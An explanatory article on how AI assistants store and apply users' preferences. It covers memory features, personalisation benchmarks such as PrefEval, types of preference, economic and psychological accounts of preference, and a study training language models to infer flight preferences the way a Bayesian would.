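# Do AI assistants learn a user's preferences and apply them to new recommendations?

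## How the tests work

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around a large language model, a system that produces text in reply to text. People reveal a good deal about themselves when they ask an assistant what to read, where to eat or how to word an email. Personalisation means using that information to fit later answers to the person. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the replies.

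In this research, a preference is a lasting tendency to favour some options over others. Preferences include tastes, values, constraints such as a gluten allergy, and working style, which is how a person wants work done and reported. A stated preference is one the user has put into words, while an implicit preference is one the assistant has to infer from the user's choices, reactions or stories.

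Suppose a user named Ana tells her assistant that she gave up on a 900-page fantasy novel. Some days later, she writes that she loved a 200-page Japanese detective story. She also tells the assistant that she wants her work memos to open with the conclusion. The rule about memos is a stated preference. Her remarks about the books are reactions, so any preference they reveal about fiction is implicit. Developers sometimes use "implicit" more broadly. In *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI counts even "I live near San Francisco" as an implicit preference, because it should make suggestions local.

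### What an assistant can know about a user

The model almost never learns from its conversations. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) distinguishes three things that are usually called memory: what the model learned in training, the text it is given during the current exchange, and what the application stores for later. Training sets the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, and chatting doesn't change them. Even within a single conversation, the application typically resends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, to the model with each new one.

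When Ana asks for a book, the only information the model has about her is in its context window, the text it can process at once. That text can come from the current conversation, standing instructions or memory. Ana writes the standing instructions herself (ChatGPT and Gemini call them custom instructions) to tell the assistant what to know about her and how to answer. Memory, in the narrower sense that matters for the tests, means notes about the user that an assistant keeps between conversations and reads before answering. With permission, some assistants also draw on email, photos and files.

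By late 2026 the main assistants all keep notes of this kind, though they write them differently. ChatGPT's saved memories, launched in 2024, were a list of separate items, and ChatGPT added one only after a strong cue such as "remember". In 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads past chats and builds a picture of the user without being asked. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes the newer system as a broad, continually revised summary and labels the old list "legacy". Anthropic has gone the other way. According to its *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude used to write one summary of a user's chats every 24 hours, as it still does for a small number of organisations, but now saves individual topics during the conversation.

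What the assistants store overlaps a good deal. Anthropic lists a user's role and projects, the people and places in their life, and their communication preferences and working style. Its memory is on by default for personal plans and leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in. Microsoft lists communication style, favourite topics, work goals and recurring tasks for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Gemini can draw on custom instructions, past chats and connected apps such as Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, and according to Google's *Personal Intelligence* it works out for each prompt whether any of these could help. In November 2026 Google also began rolling out a page where users can read and correct what Gemini has stored. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that the page sorts the details under headings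 that include work, interests and preferences. Ana's rule about memos and her detective story are both the kinds of detail these companies say they store.

None of the assistants keeps or consults everything about a user. OpenAI says ChatGPT does not retain every detail or search a user's history for every response. In *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, the company advises users to add anything that must always be considered to the saved list, since a passing remark about liking Thai food only "may" influence a later answer about lunch. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, notes that Gemini 3 could take in a million tokens at once (a token is a short word or a piece of one), but that one person's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Google's software therefore selects the pieces that seem relevant and puts only those into the context.

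The notes are also interpretations. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, observes that a memory log holds less of what users said than of what a system inferred they meant. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The memory system too readily infers that the allergy is gone, and the mistaken note then shapes every later recommendation. Benchmarks often bypass note-taking by placing the whole conversation in the context or supplying ready-made notes. Such benchmarks test how a model uses the information it has about a user, so a good score does not show how well a commercial product takes notes.

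### The basic test

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark that is a clear example of how these tests are usually designed.

1. The user reveals a preference.
2. Unrelated conversation follows. PrefEval takes it from a public collection of a million real chats with language models, and the filler can run to 100,000 tokens.
3. The user makes a request to which a generic answer would probably be wrong, given the preference.
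4. A grader checks whether the reply respects the preference.

In the researchers' example, the user mentions disliking jazz and, some time afterwards, wants ideas for a trip to New Orleans. Jazz is one of the city's main attractions, so a standard list of sights will very likely include it. An assistant that uses the earlier remark will leave out the jazz and suggest something else. The researchers call giving an answer that fits a known preference, without a reminder from the user, "preference following".

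A conversation is a series of turns $(u_1, b_1), \ldots, (u_m, b_m)$, where each $u$ is a message from the user and each $b$ is the model's reply. The preference $p$ appears somewhere in the conversation. The request $q$ is the final message, $u_m$, and only the final reply, $b_m$, is scored. Unless they say otherwise, Zhao and colleagues put the preference at the start, so the amount of filler determines how far it is from the request.

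The third step provides most of the design's value. Suppose the user had said that he loves jazz. An assistant with no information about him would pass by recommending the jazz clubs, as it would to any tourist. An item measures knowledge of the user only if the answer that suits most people is wrong for this user. Researchers can check this with a blind test, running the same items without the preference and counting how many the model still passes. Gemini users have had a rough version of this test, since Google describes an option, "Try without personalization", that regenerates the same answer without the personal material.

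With everyday requests, the two kinds of answer are seldom so easy to tell apart. OpenAI's post on dreaming shows two replies to a user planning a few free days in Singapore. The user enjoys wildlife photography, wants hotels with strong air conditioning and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. Without memory, ChatGPT proposed the skyline, Chinatown, food halls and perhaps cocktails. With memory, it gave a whole day to the wildlife parks at Mandai and favoured restaurants that take reservations. The second plan clearly suits the user better, but both plans include Gardens by the Bay on the first day, with the same two conservatories, and both suggest the Botanic Gardens. A grader could mistake these shared suggestions for personalisation in the plan made without memory. The New Orleans item avoids this problem because an answer fails if it suggests even one jazz club.

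The first step of the test, in which the user reveals a preference, can also vary. PrefEval has 1,000 pairs of preference and request across 20 everyday topics, each in three versions, for a total of 3,000 items. In the plainest version, the user states the preference in one sentence. In another, the assistant offers several options and the user accepts or rejects some of them. For example, our traveller might turn down a jazz brunch and pick the food tour. In the third version, which is the hardest to read, the user mentions the preference in passing, in a single sentence of a four-to-eight-turn conversation about something else. The final request is the same in all three, so any difference in score should come from how the user revealed the preference.

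Developers run similar tests on their own products. OpenAI describes one in which a user who has said "I'm vegetarian" later asks for meal-prep ideas, and the reply must suggest vegetarian meals. ChatGPT's overall score for preference adherence rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Those figures compare ChatGPT with its earlier version on OpenAI's own test items, so they are evidence of progress but a poor guide to how ChatGPT compares with other assistants.

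### Four abilities behind one answer

When an assistant recommends a jazz club to a user who hates jazz, the reply alone rarely shows what went wrong, because a good recommendation depends on at least four abilities.

The model must first identify the preference, treating a remark as a lasting fact about the user and not just as part of the chat. It must later retrieve that fact from far back in the conversation or from stored notes. It must then connect the fact to the request, which can be hard because a question about New Orleans may not contain the word "music". Finally, it must act on the preference with a reply that avoids jazz and is still useful to a visitor. Zhao and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions, which they call preference inference, long-context retrieval, personalization proactiveness and preference following.

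Researchers can test the four skills separately by changing the item so that the model no longer needs one of them. Stating the preference outright makes it much easier to notice. A search tool can retrieve the relevant earlier exchange for the model and place it next to the request. With a reminder to consider the user's preferences, the model doesn't have to recognize on its own that they matter. If the reminder alone turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model could evidently find and follow the preference but had failed to connect it with the request. Several models from 2024 improved steeply in short conversations when given such a reminder. The separation is rough, though, because the reminder may also help with retrieval by prompting the model to look for the preferences.

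The wrong answers themselves hold some clues. PrefEval's graders put four yes-or-no questions to each free-text reply: whether it violates the preference, whether it acknowledges the preference, whether it invents one, and whether it helps. The combinations sort failures into types, which look like this for New Orleans:

| Type of failure | What the reply looks like | What probably went wrong |
|---|---|---|
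| Unaware | Recommends jazz clubs with no mention of the user's dislike | Noticing, retrieving or seeing the relevance; the reply does not show which |
| Hallucinated preference | Credits the user with some other taste and recommends jazz | Noticing or retrieving |
| Inconsistent | Mentions the dislike of jazz, then recommends a jazz club | Acting |
| Unhelpful | Avoids jazz but offers no real suggestions | Often retrieving, sometimes acting |

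The types come from Zhao and colleagues, but the interpretations in the right-hand column do not. The unhelpful type is useful because without it a model could score well by recommending nothing. The unaware type is the least informative because three different faults produce the same reply.

### Answer formats

Tests use one of three answer formats. In multiple choice, the model picks from a short list of options (four in PrefEval), where one fits the user's preference and the others conflict with it. In true-or-false, the model judges whether a single statement or suggestion fits the user. In free text, the model writes an ordinary reply, and a person or an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers against written criteria) decides whether the reply respects the preference.

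*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) points out that free text is closest to real use, and many of the models in that study failed to bring up and follow preferences unprompted in this format. Multiple choice is probably easier because the options can hint at which preference matters. A list in which three options feature jazz and one does not draws attention to music, but a real traveller asking about New Orleans gives the assistant no such list.

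### Neglect and over-personalisation

Neglect occurs when an answer ignores a preference that should have guided it. Ana asks for a memo to her manager about a late supplier, and the assistant writes three paragraphs on the history of the contract before recommending a replacement in the last line, even though her rule about conclusions was in the notes and plainly applied. Venkatachary's list of known problems with Gemini includes a similar case, in which a user says "I don't usually eat steak" and a week later gets a steakhouse recommendation.

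Over-personalisation, the opposite error, is using what is known about the user where it is irrelevant, unwelcome, repetitive or harmful to the answer. For example, Ana asks for a letter to a colleague whose father has died, and the draft opens by saying that the team will cover the colleague's projects until the 14th. Ana still likes conclusions first, as she did for the memo, but that preference doesn't suit this letter. A preference's applicability is whether it should guide the present answer, given that it is still true of the user. Venkatachary calls this fault in Gemini "tunnel vision", and gives the example of a coffee lover who asks for a trip to Australia and receives an itinerary built around coffee shops.

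The basic test only detects when a model ignores a preference. A model that applied every preference to every request would get full marks on the New Orleans item but write Ana's condolence letter badly. Some newer benchmarks therefore also test whether a model leaves a preference out when it doesn't apply. *PairPref* (2026) keeps the preference and the request the same but changes the situation, so a model does well only if it uses the preference in one case and not in the other. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *BenchPreS* that the models that adhered most strongly to users' preferences also over-applied them more.

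## What a remark about taste tells an assistant

Whether a model has neglected or over-applied a preference depends on what the user's remark supported. Ana's remark that she loved a 200-page Japanese detective story supports few conclusions about her taste, because it concerns only one book and she hasn't said whether she liked the length, the plot or the setting. If she later describes her taste in general terms, the assistant can conclude more, but how much more depends on how she words it, and people seldom word such things carefully.

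### Four kinds of preference

*Towards Natural Personalization*, which introduced a benchmark called RealPref, sorts preferences into four kinds. A relative preference favours one thing over another. A negative preference is an aversion to something, with anything else acceptable. An exclusive preference accepts one thing and rejects the rest, and a positive preference is a liking that carries no aversion to the alternatives. Ana might express all four about books:

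| Kind | Ana's remark | What it rules out | What it makes likelier | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | "I'd rather read a detective story than a fantasy novel" | Putting the fantasy novel first when a comparable detective story is available | Detective stories, on any list with both | Whether she is keen on either, and all other genres |
| Negative | "No more 900-page novels" | Very long novels | Shorter books, slightly | Which shorter books she would enjoy |
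| Exclusive | "I only read fiction on paper" | E-books and audiobooks of fiction | Printed editions | Which printed books |
| Positive | "I love Japanese detective stories" | Nothing | Japanese detective stories, and perhaps similar books | Every other kind of book |

Set notation makes the differences exact. Let $A$ be the options that a remark names and $S$ the options that Ana would be happy to accept. A negative remark means that $A$ and $S$ don't overlap. An exclusive remark means $S \subseteq A$, so everything she accepts is in the named group, though she may not accept the whole group. A positive remark means roughly $A \subseteq S$, since she will like most of the named group, and $S$ may contain any other options too. A relative remark only ranks pairs of options, other things being equal. It doesn't define $S$, because Ana might accept both members of a pair or neither.

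The positive and exclusive formulas are converses of each other, so reading "I love Japanese detective stories" as "I want only Japanese detective stories" is the same mistake as concluding that all animals are dogs because all dogs are animals. This is an over-generalisation even when the assistant is still recommending books. If Ana asks for ten holiday books and gets ten Japanese detective stories, the list is bad even though each suggestion is defensible.

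Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, call this error a filter bubble, meaning that the reply contains only suggestions that match the preference when general ones would also have been appropriate. They label each pairing of a preference and a request by how far the preference should shape the answer. "Ignore" means it should have no effect, "Support" means the answer should mix matching and general suggestions, and "Dominate" means the answer should contain only matching ones. A positive preference usually gets "Support" and an exclusive one "Dominate", but the label also depends on the request. If Ana, who likes Japanese detective stories, asks for "another one like that", the whole list should be Japanese detective stories.

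People seem to agree fairly well about these judgements. Feng and colleagues had more than 1,000 pairings checked by hand, and the checkers agreed on about 92% of them at first. People who labelled the final test items without seeing the official labels matched 86% of the "Ignore" labels, 98% of "Dominate" and all of "Support". When they had several preferences to judge at once, they matched the entire set only 73% of the time. The researchers had already settled the disputed cases by a fixed procedure, so everyday remarks are probably harder to judge than these figures suggest.

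Real remarks also fit the four kinds imperfectly. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, suggests that a user might correct Google's assistant by writing "Remember, I prefer window seats". This relative preference should decide between a free window seat and a free aisle seat, but if only aisle seats remain, the user presumably still wants to fly. Venkatachary gives another possible correction, "remember that I don't eat meat", which is a negative preference that excludes both steak and chicken. The user in the earlier steakhouse example said something weaker, "I don't usually eat steak". Because "usually" allows for exceptions, the assistant shouldn't suggest a steakhouse by default, but it doesn't have to rule one out.

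Negative preferences, like the dislike of jazz in the New Orleans item, are the easiest to test because they, unlike positive ones, can be violated by a single suggestion.

### Tastes, constraints, values and moods

People can make the same remark for different reasons, and the reason determines which later requests an assistant should apply it to. For example, four people might each tell an assistant "no milk for me". One dislikes the flavour, one is allergic, one objects to dairy farming and one feels queasy this morning.

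Someone who dislikes the flavour of milk is avoiding an experience, so her preference weakens as the experience changes. She may refuse milk in her tea but happily eat a cake made with it. An assistant can use her taste as a reason to favour some options over similar ones, but it should usually ignore that taste when she is buying for somebody else.

**Constraint.** An allergy rules out any food that contains the allergen, including sauces, airline meals and protein powder, regardless of flavour, reviews or price. It applies only to what the allergic person will eat, so the gluten allergy in the earlier bakery example had no bearing on the friend's sponge cake.

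Constraints also differ in how much harm a mistake does. Let $p$ be the chance that "no milk" means an allergy, $g$ the benefit of suggesting a milky dish to someone who could have enjoyed it, and $L$ the harm to someone who is allergic. The suggestion is worth making only if $(1-p)g > pL$, or equivalently $p < g/(g+L)$. If the harm is a thousand times the benefit, the assistant should leave out the milk whenever the chance of an allergy exceeds about one in a thousand. It can also ask the user a short question to find out whether they are allergic.

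**Value.** A value applies wherever the reason behind it does, so it can cover products that have little else in common. Suppose Ana buys only cosmetics that weren't tested on animals. Her reason also applies to shampoo and washing powder. Unlike a taste or an allergy, it probably applies to presents too, since she is unlikely to want to buy her sister a perfume tested on animals.

*Towards Natural Personalization* gives a similar example, in which someone who prefers cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products may also favour natural, eco-friendly cleaning supplies. Someone who cares about the environment when buying beauty products has the same reason to choose an eco-friendly cleaner. "Natural" is a further guess, because a manufacturer can test a plant-based cleaner on animals. Other concerns can also outweigh a person's values. Ana may refuse the mascara and still take an antibiotic tested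 on animals, so an assistant that knows her view should not hide the antibiotic from her.

A remark about mood, such as "Nothing sad tonight", should affect only tonight's film recommendation. A mood isn't a preference in the sense used here, because it isn't a lasting tendency. If the assistant saves the remark in its notes as "dislikes sad films", it will treat one evening's mood as a permanent taste.

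The opposite problem arises when a lasting taste doesn't suit the current request. Feng and colleagues describe a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help with sleep. The software that searches the stored notes finds this taste because it and the request both concern sound, and the model may then recommend fast tracks. The note is accurate, but the model should not use it when recommending audio for sleep.

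### Revealed, reported and constructed preferences

These distinctions assume that Ana has a taste for the assistant to get right. That is reasonable for detective stories, which she has read, but less clear for opera if she has never been to one or thought about it. Economists and psychologists have given different accounts of what a preference is, and these lead to different answers about whether she has one about opera.

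In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), the economist Paul Samuelson sought to base a theory of demand on purchases instead of utility, a quantity of satisfaction that nobody can observe. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she ranks the first above the second. If she is consistent, she will never buy the second when she can afford the first. In symbols, suppose she buys $x$ at prices $p$ and $y$ at different prices $p'$. If $p \cdot y \le p \cdot x$, she could have afforded $y$ when she bought $x$. Consistency then requires that $p' \cdot x > p' \cdot y$, which means $x$ was too expensive when she bought $y$. Samuelson later called this revealed preference.

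On this account, Ana has revealed no preference about opera because she has never had the chance to choose it or turn it down. The assistant can forecast whether she would accept a ticket, and the forecast becomes right or wrong when she chooses. Samuelson's rule tests whether choices among the same goods are consistent, so it can't be used to infer her taste in opera from the books she has bought.

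On a second account, people's preferences are whatever they report about themselves, as in a survey, so the user's answer settles whether the assistant is right. An assistant could still be right about opera before Ana has considered it, provided she agrees when asked. But her agreement is weaker evidence if she has never tried opera, because she is then making a forecast rather than drawing on experience, and she may be no better at it than the assistant.

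According to the third account, people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence for this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They offered people pairs of bets with similar average winnings. One bet gave a high chance of a small prize, and the other gave a lower chance of a large one. People first chose between the two bets and later priced each one separately. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. If they had a settled ranking, they should have ranked the bets the same way both times. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that the two questions prompt different ways of thinking, and that people naming a price start from the size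 of the prize and adjust too little for the odds.

Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found a related result with strawberry jam in *Thinking Too Much* (1991). They picked five jams that experts for *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Students tasted all five. Half of them then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the other half answered questions on an unrelated subject, and then everyone rated the jams. The average correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.11 for those who had analysed their reasons and 0.55 for the others. Wilson and Schooler argued that people asked for reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words, such as a jam's texture, and adjust their opinion to match.

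Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for taste, since a student may sincerely enjoy the 44th-ranked jam. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that asking for reasons changes the ratings than that it makes them worse. The change still matters for an assistant, because if it asks Ana why she loved the detective story, she may give a reason that is easy to say, such as "because it was short". She may then come to believe it, and the assistant may rely on it.

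If preferences are constructed, Ana may have no taste for or against opera for the assistant to discover before it makes a suggestion. The suggestion helps to create her taste, and a warm description of one production could create a different taste than a bare listing would. Some suggestions are still much more likely than others to lead to an evening she is glad of. But several may be equally good, and a test that accepts only one of them will mark the others wrong.

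The idea that people construct their preferences when asked is most convincing for unfamiliar things and awkward trade-offs. A nut allergy doesn't depend on how someone words a question, and Ana's dislike of very long novels probably doesn't depend on it much. People's choices and reports are usually good evidence of a stable preference when the taste is a familiar one. When it isn't, an assistant would do better to suggest something for Ana to try than to tell her what she likes.

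### Photographs at a golf course

A user's choices can mislead an assistant even when the user's taste is settled. In Google's announcement of Gemini's personalisation, Woodward gives the example of a user who appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course. Gemini might assume that the user loves golf, when the user actually goes there out of love for their son.

The number of photos makes the wrong conclusion look safe. Write $G$ for "this person loves golf", $N$ for "this person is there for a son who plays", and $d$ for the photos. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two explanations after seeing the photos:

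$$\frac{P(G \mid d)}{P(N \mid d)} = \frac{P(d \mid G)}{P(d \mid N)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(N)}$$

The photos change the odds only if they are more likely under one explanation than the other. A keen golfer and a devoted parent could both have hundreds of pictures from the course, so the first fraction on the right is close to 1 and the odds hardly move. Three hundred such photos are no more useful than thirty for telling the two explanations apart. Other details would help more, such as who is holding the club, or whether the user ever goes when the son is away.

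Under Samuelson's theory, the parent's choice of the golf course over other ways of spending a Saturday reveals a real preference. But the theory applies to whole baskets, and this one contained golf, fresh air and time with the son. The choice shows that the parent preferred this basket to the alternatives, without showing which item made it attractive.

Venkatachary reports similar errors with purchases. Gemini might take a receipt for heavy metal tickets as a sign of the user's taste when the tickets were a birthday present for a brother. It might also miss that the user returned the first book in a series the day after buying it, and recommend the second.

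Woodward's remedy for the golf mistake is to tell Gemini "I don't like golf". That corrects the false belief, and on the second account of preference it settles the question. But an assistant that applied this negative preference too literally could leave out the hotel beside the course where the son has a tournament. "I only go because my son plays" would be a better correction, since it explains the visits as well as the user's opinion of golf.

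### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published guidance on how much their models should infer from what a user hasn't said. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, and is used in training. Anthropic asks Claude to look for the most plausible reading of what a person wants, including the goal behind the request and the unstated standards a response should meet, such as staying in the programming language already in use. It also tells Claude not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

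OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which accompanied the version of 29 October 2026, OpenAI argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgement where their instructions don't address the situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version's subsection "consider context carefully" explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules, and Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that style should now depend more on the user's preferences.

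In one of the new examples, a user who has told ChatGPT in another conversation that she is pregnant wants a message asking her colleagues to change the restaurant. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) explains that the message should not mention the pregnancy. Knowing a fact about the user, even a relevant one, doesn't mean the model may repeat it to other people.

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) required the assistant to consider plausible implicit goals and preferences, using the user's history where available, but never to pursue goals on its own that the instructions neither stated nor logically required. If a user was having trouble with a colleague, for example, the assistant could suggest ways to approach the colleague but could not message the colleague itself. When the user's intent was unclear, it was supposed to give a robust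 answer or a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 rules are probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants. They are a weaker guide to ChatGPT's behavior, since OpenAI acknowledges, in a line Cornelißen quotes, that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

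Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have answers that are right for several reasons, so they help little with difficult cases. The pregnancy example arguably has this fault, since hardly anyone would want the message to mention the pregnancy. The golf photographs would make a harder example. Under the 2025 rule, an assistant planning a weekend away for that parent could propose a trip that doesn't depend on golf, say it had noticed the visits to the course, and ask who the golfer is.

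## Inferring preferences from a user's choices

The golf photographs hardly changed the odds because they were about equally likely under both explanations. An assistant that sees someone choose films or flights can use Bayesian inference, applying Bayes' rule after each choice. It starts with several possible accounts of the user's taste and a probability for each. After each choice, it raises the probability of the accounts that made the choice likely and lowers the others.

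### Ana picks two films

Suppose an assistant starts with three equally likely hypotheses about Ana, which are that she wants short films, that she wants comedies, or that she doesn't care about length or genre. She then picks a short drama over a long comedy. Someone who wants short films might do this nine times in ten, and someone who wants comedies might do it one time in ten. Someone who doesn't care about either would do it half the time. Each of these figures is a likelihood, the probability of the choice if the hypothesis is true.

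The assistant multiplies each hypothesis's probability by its likelihood, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. For a hypothesis $h$ and a choice $c$:

$$P(h \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(c \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

For "wants short films", the product is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.9 = 0.30$. The three products add up to 0.50, so the new probability is $0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60$. Ana then picks a short comedy over a long one, and the assistant repeats the calculation, starting from the updated probabilities.

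| Hypothesis | Start | Likelihood of first choice | After first choice | Likelihood of second choice | After second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants short films | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Wants comedies | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Indifferent to both | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.23 |

Both films in the second choice were comedies, so the choice doesn't help determine whether Ana likes comedies or is indifferent to them. The odds between those two hypotheses stay at one to five. The films differed only in length, so the choice is evidence about her preferences on length.

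To predict whether Ana would pick another short drama over another long comedy, the assistant averages over all three hypotheses: $0.73 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.23 \times 0.5 \approx 0.77$. Using only the leading hypothesis, that she prefers short films, would give 0.9, which is too confident after two choices.

The assistant also left out the possibility that Ana was short of time that night. If she was, she had about a 0.9 probability of picking the short film each time. If all four hypotheses start at 0.25, the two choices leave "wants short films" and "was short of time" at 0.42 each. Ten more choices of short films on the same evening wouldn't separate them, because each choice has the same 0.9 probability under both hypotheses.

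Ana's choice on a free Sunday would be better evidence of whether she has a lasting taste for short films than any number of choices made when she was short of time. Someone who wants short films should still pick one nine times in ten, while someone who had only been in a hurry should pick one about half the time. If Ana picks a short film on Sunday too, the odds in favour of a lasting taste rise from even to nine to five.

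*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) presents a recommender in which a language model writes several competing one-sentence interpretations of each thing a shopper does. For instance, when a shopper chose a decorative version of an item over plainer ones, one interpretation was that the shopper "values subtle luxury and aesthetic harmony". The interpretations are only useful if they include mundane ones, such as that the item was a gift.

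### Flights for 624 simulated travellers

Nobody knows the correct likelihoods for a real Ana, so researchers who compare an assistant with the Bayesian standard tend to simulate users, whose tastes they can set. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user never states a preference.

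Each simulated user scores a flight $o$ with a simple formula and picks the flight with the highest score:

$$r(o;\theta) = \theta^{\top}\phi(o) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \theta_k\,\phi_k(o)$$

Here $\phi(o)$ lists the flight's four features on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\theta$ lists the user's weight for each feature, which can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A negative weight means the user wants less of that feature. Five possible weights for four features give 625 combinations. The researchers dropped the combination in which every weight is 0, which leaves 624.

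For example, a user might choose between a cheap, slow flight (price 0.2, duration 0.8) and an expensive, fast one (price 0.6, duration 0.1). A user with a weight of −1 on price, −0.5 on duration and 0 on everything else scores the cheap flight −0.60 and the fast one −0.65, so they choose the cheap one. If the price and duration weights are swapped, the scores are −0.90 and −0.40, and the user chooses the fast one. An assistant that sees someone choose the cheap flight can therefore rule out the swapped weights.

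Qiu and colleagues' comparison program, the Bayesian Assistant, infers a user's preferences from their choices. It starts with all 624 sets of weights equally likely. After each choice, it discards the sets that conflict with it, and it recommends flights using the average of those that remain. After each round, the researchers tested every assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, where random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

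| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

These language models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are an outdated measure of what assistants can do. Most of them gained almost nothing after the first round, which is more interesting than their low scores. The Bayesian Assistant also started low, at 58%, because one choice gives little evidence of a user's preferences, but it gained 23 points over the next four rounds.

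Qiu and colleagues tried to improve the recommendations of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, by asking it to reason step by step, replacing the verbal descriptions with numbers, and running 30 rounds instead of five. None of these changes made a real difference. When they gave the model the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's tastes, its recommendations were still right only 38% of the time, so it was failing to apply preferences as well as to infer them. The model had also inferred slightly more about the user than its recommendations reflected. When the researchers asked it to rate the user's preferences and worked out the best flight from those ratings themselves, accuracy rose from 37% to 48%.

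The people in the table were 720 paid participants who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. They improved over the rounds but often defaulted to the cheapest flight. One simulated user strongly preferred early departures and didn't care about price. In one round, 60% of the participants offered this user the cheapest flight, which left at 10 p.m., instead of the 6 a.m. flight the user wanted.

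van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a plain-language account by two of the researchers, report that language models without special training use the same shortcut. With real travellers it would often work. It fails here because the simulation contains as many users who want expensive flights as users who want cheap ones, so an assistant can't score well by knowing what people are usually like. This serves much the same purpose as a blind test.

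### Training on educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues next trained three of the small models further on 6,240 example conversations. In one version of the examples, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended whatever the Bayesian Assistant would have guessed at that point, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The models learned more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses than from the right answers.

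| Task | Model | No extra training | Trained on true answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
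| Web shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

In the first round, nothing in the conversation indicates which flight the user wants, so a model trained on the true answer is learning to produce something it could not have worked out. The Bayesian guess is the best answer available from the evidence so far, and a model can learn how to derive it from that evidence.

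The researchers tested two other explanations. One was that a few mistakes in the training examples help by stopping a model from memorising them, but Gemma reached only 45% when they randomly replaced 40% of the true answers with wrong ones. The other was that the Bayesian Assistant had an advantage because it started from the correct assumption that all 624 users were equally common, but Gemma still reached 66% when they gave the assistant badly wrong starting assumptions.

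The models tested on hotels and shopping were trained only on flights. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task but uses new features, such as distance to downtown. The shopping task is much less tidy, with real product descriptions and users who want, say, a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Bayesian training helped on both tasks, although for Qwen it was only slightly better on shopping than training on true answers, and that difference could be due to chance. Models trained directly on shopping reached 81% to 84%, so some of the skill evidently doesn't transfer.

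The models carried over the skill of learning from choices. Every hotel guest and shopper was a new user whose tastes the model had to infer from the beginning. This experiment doesn't test the separate ability to use one person's taste in flights to guess what she wants in a hotel.

### What the training changed inside the model

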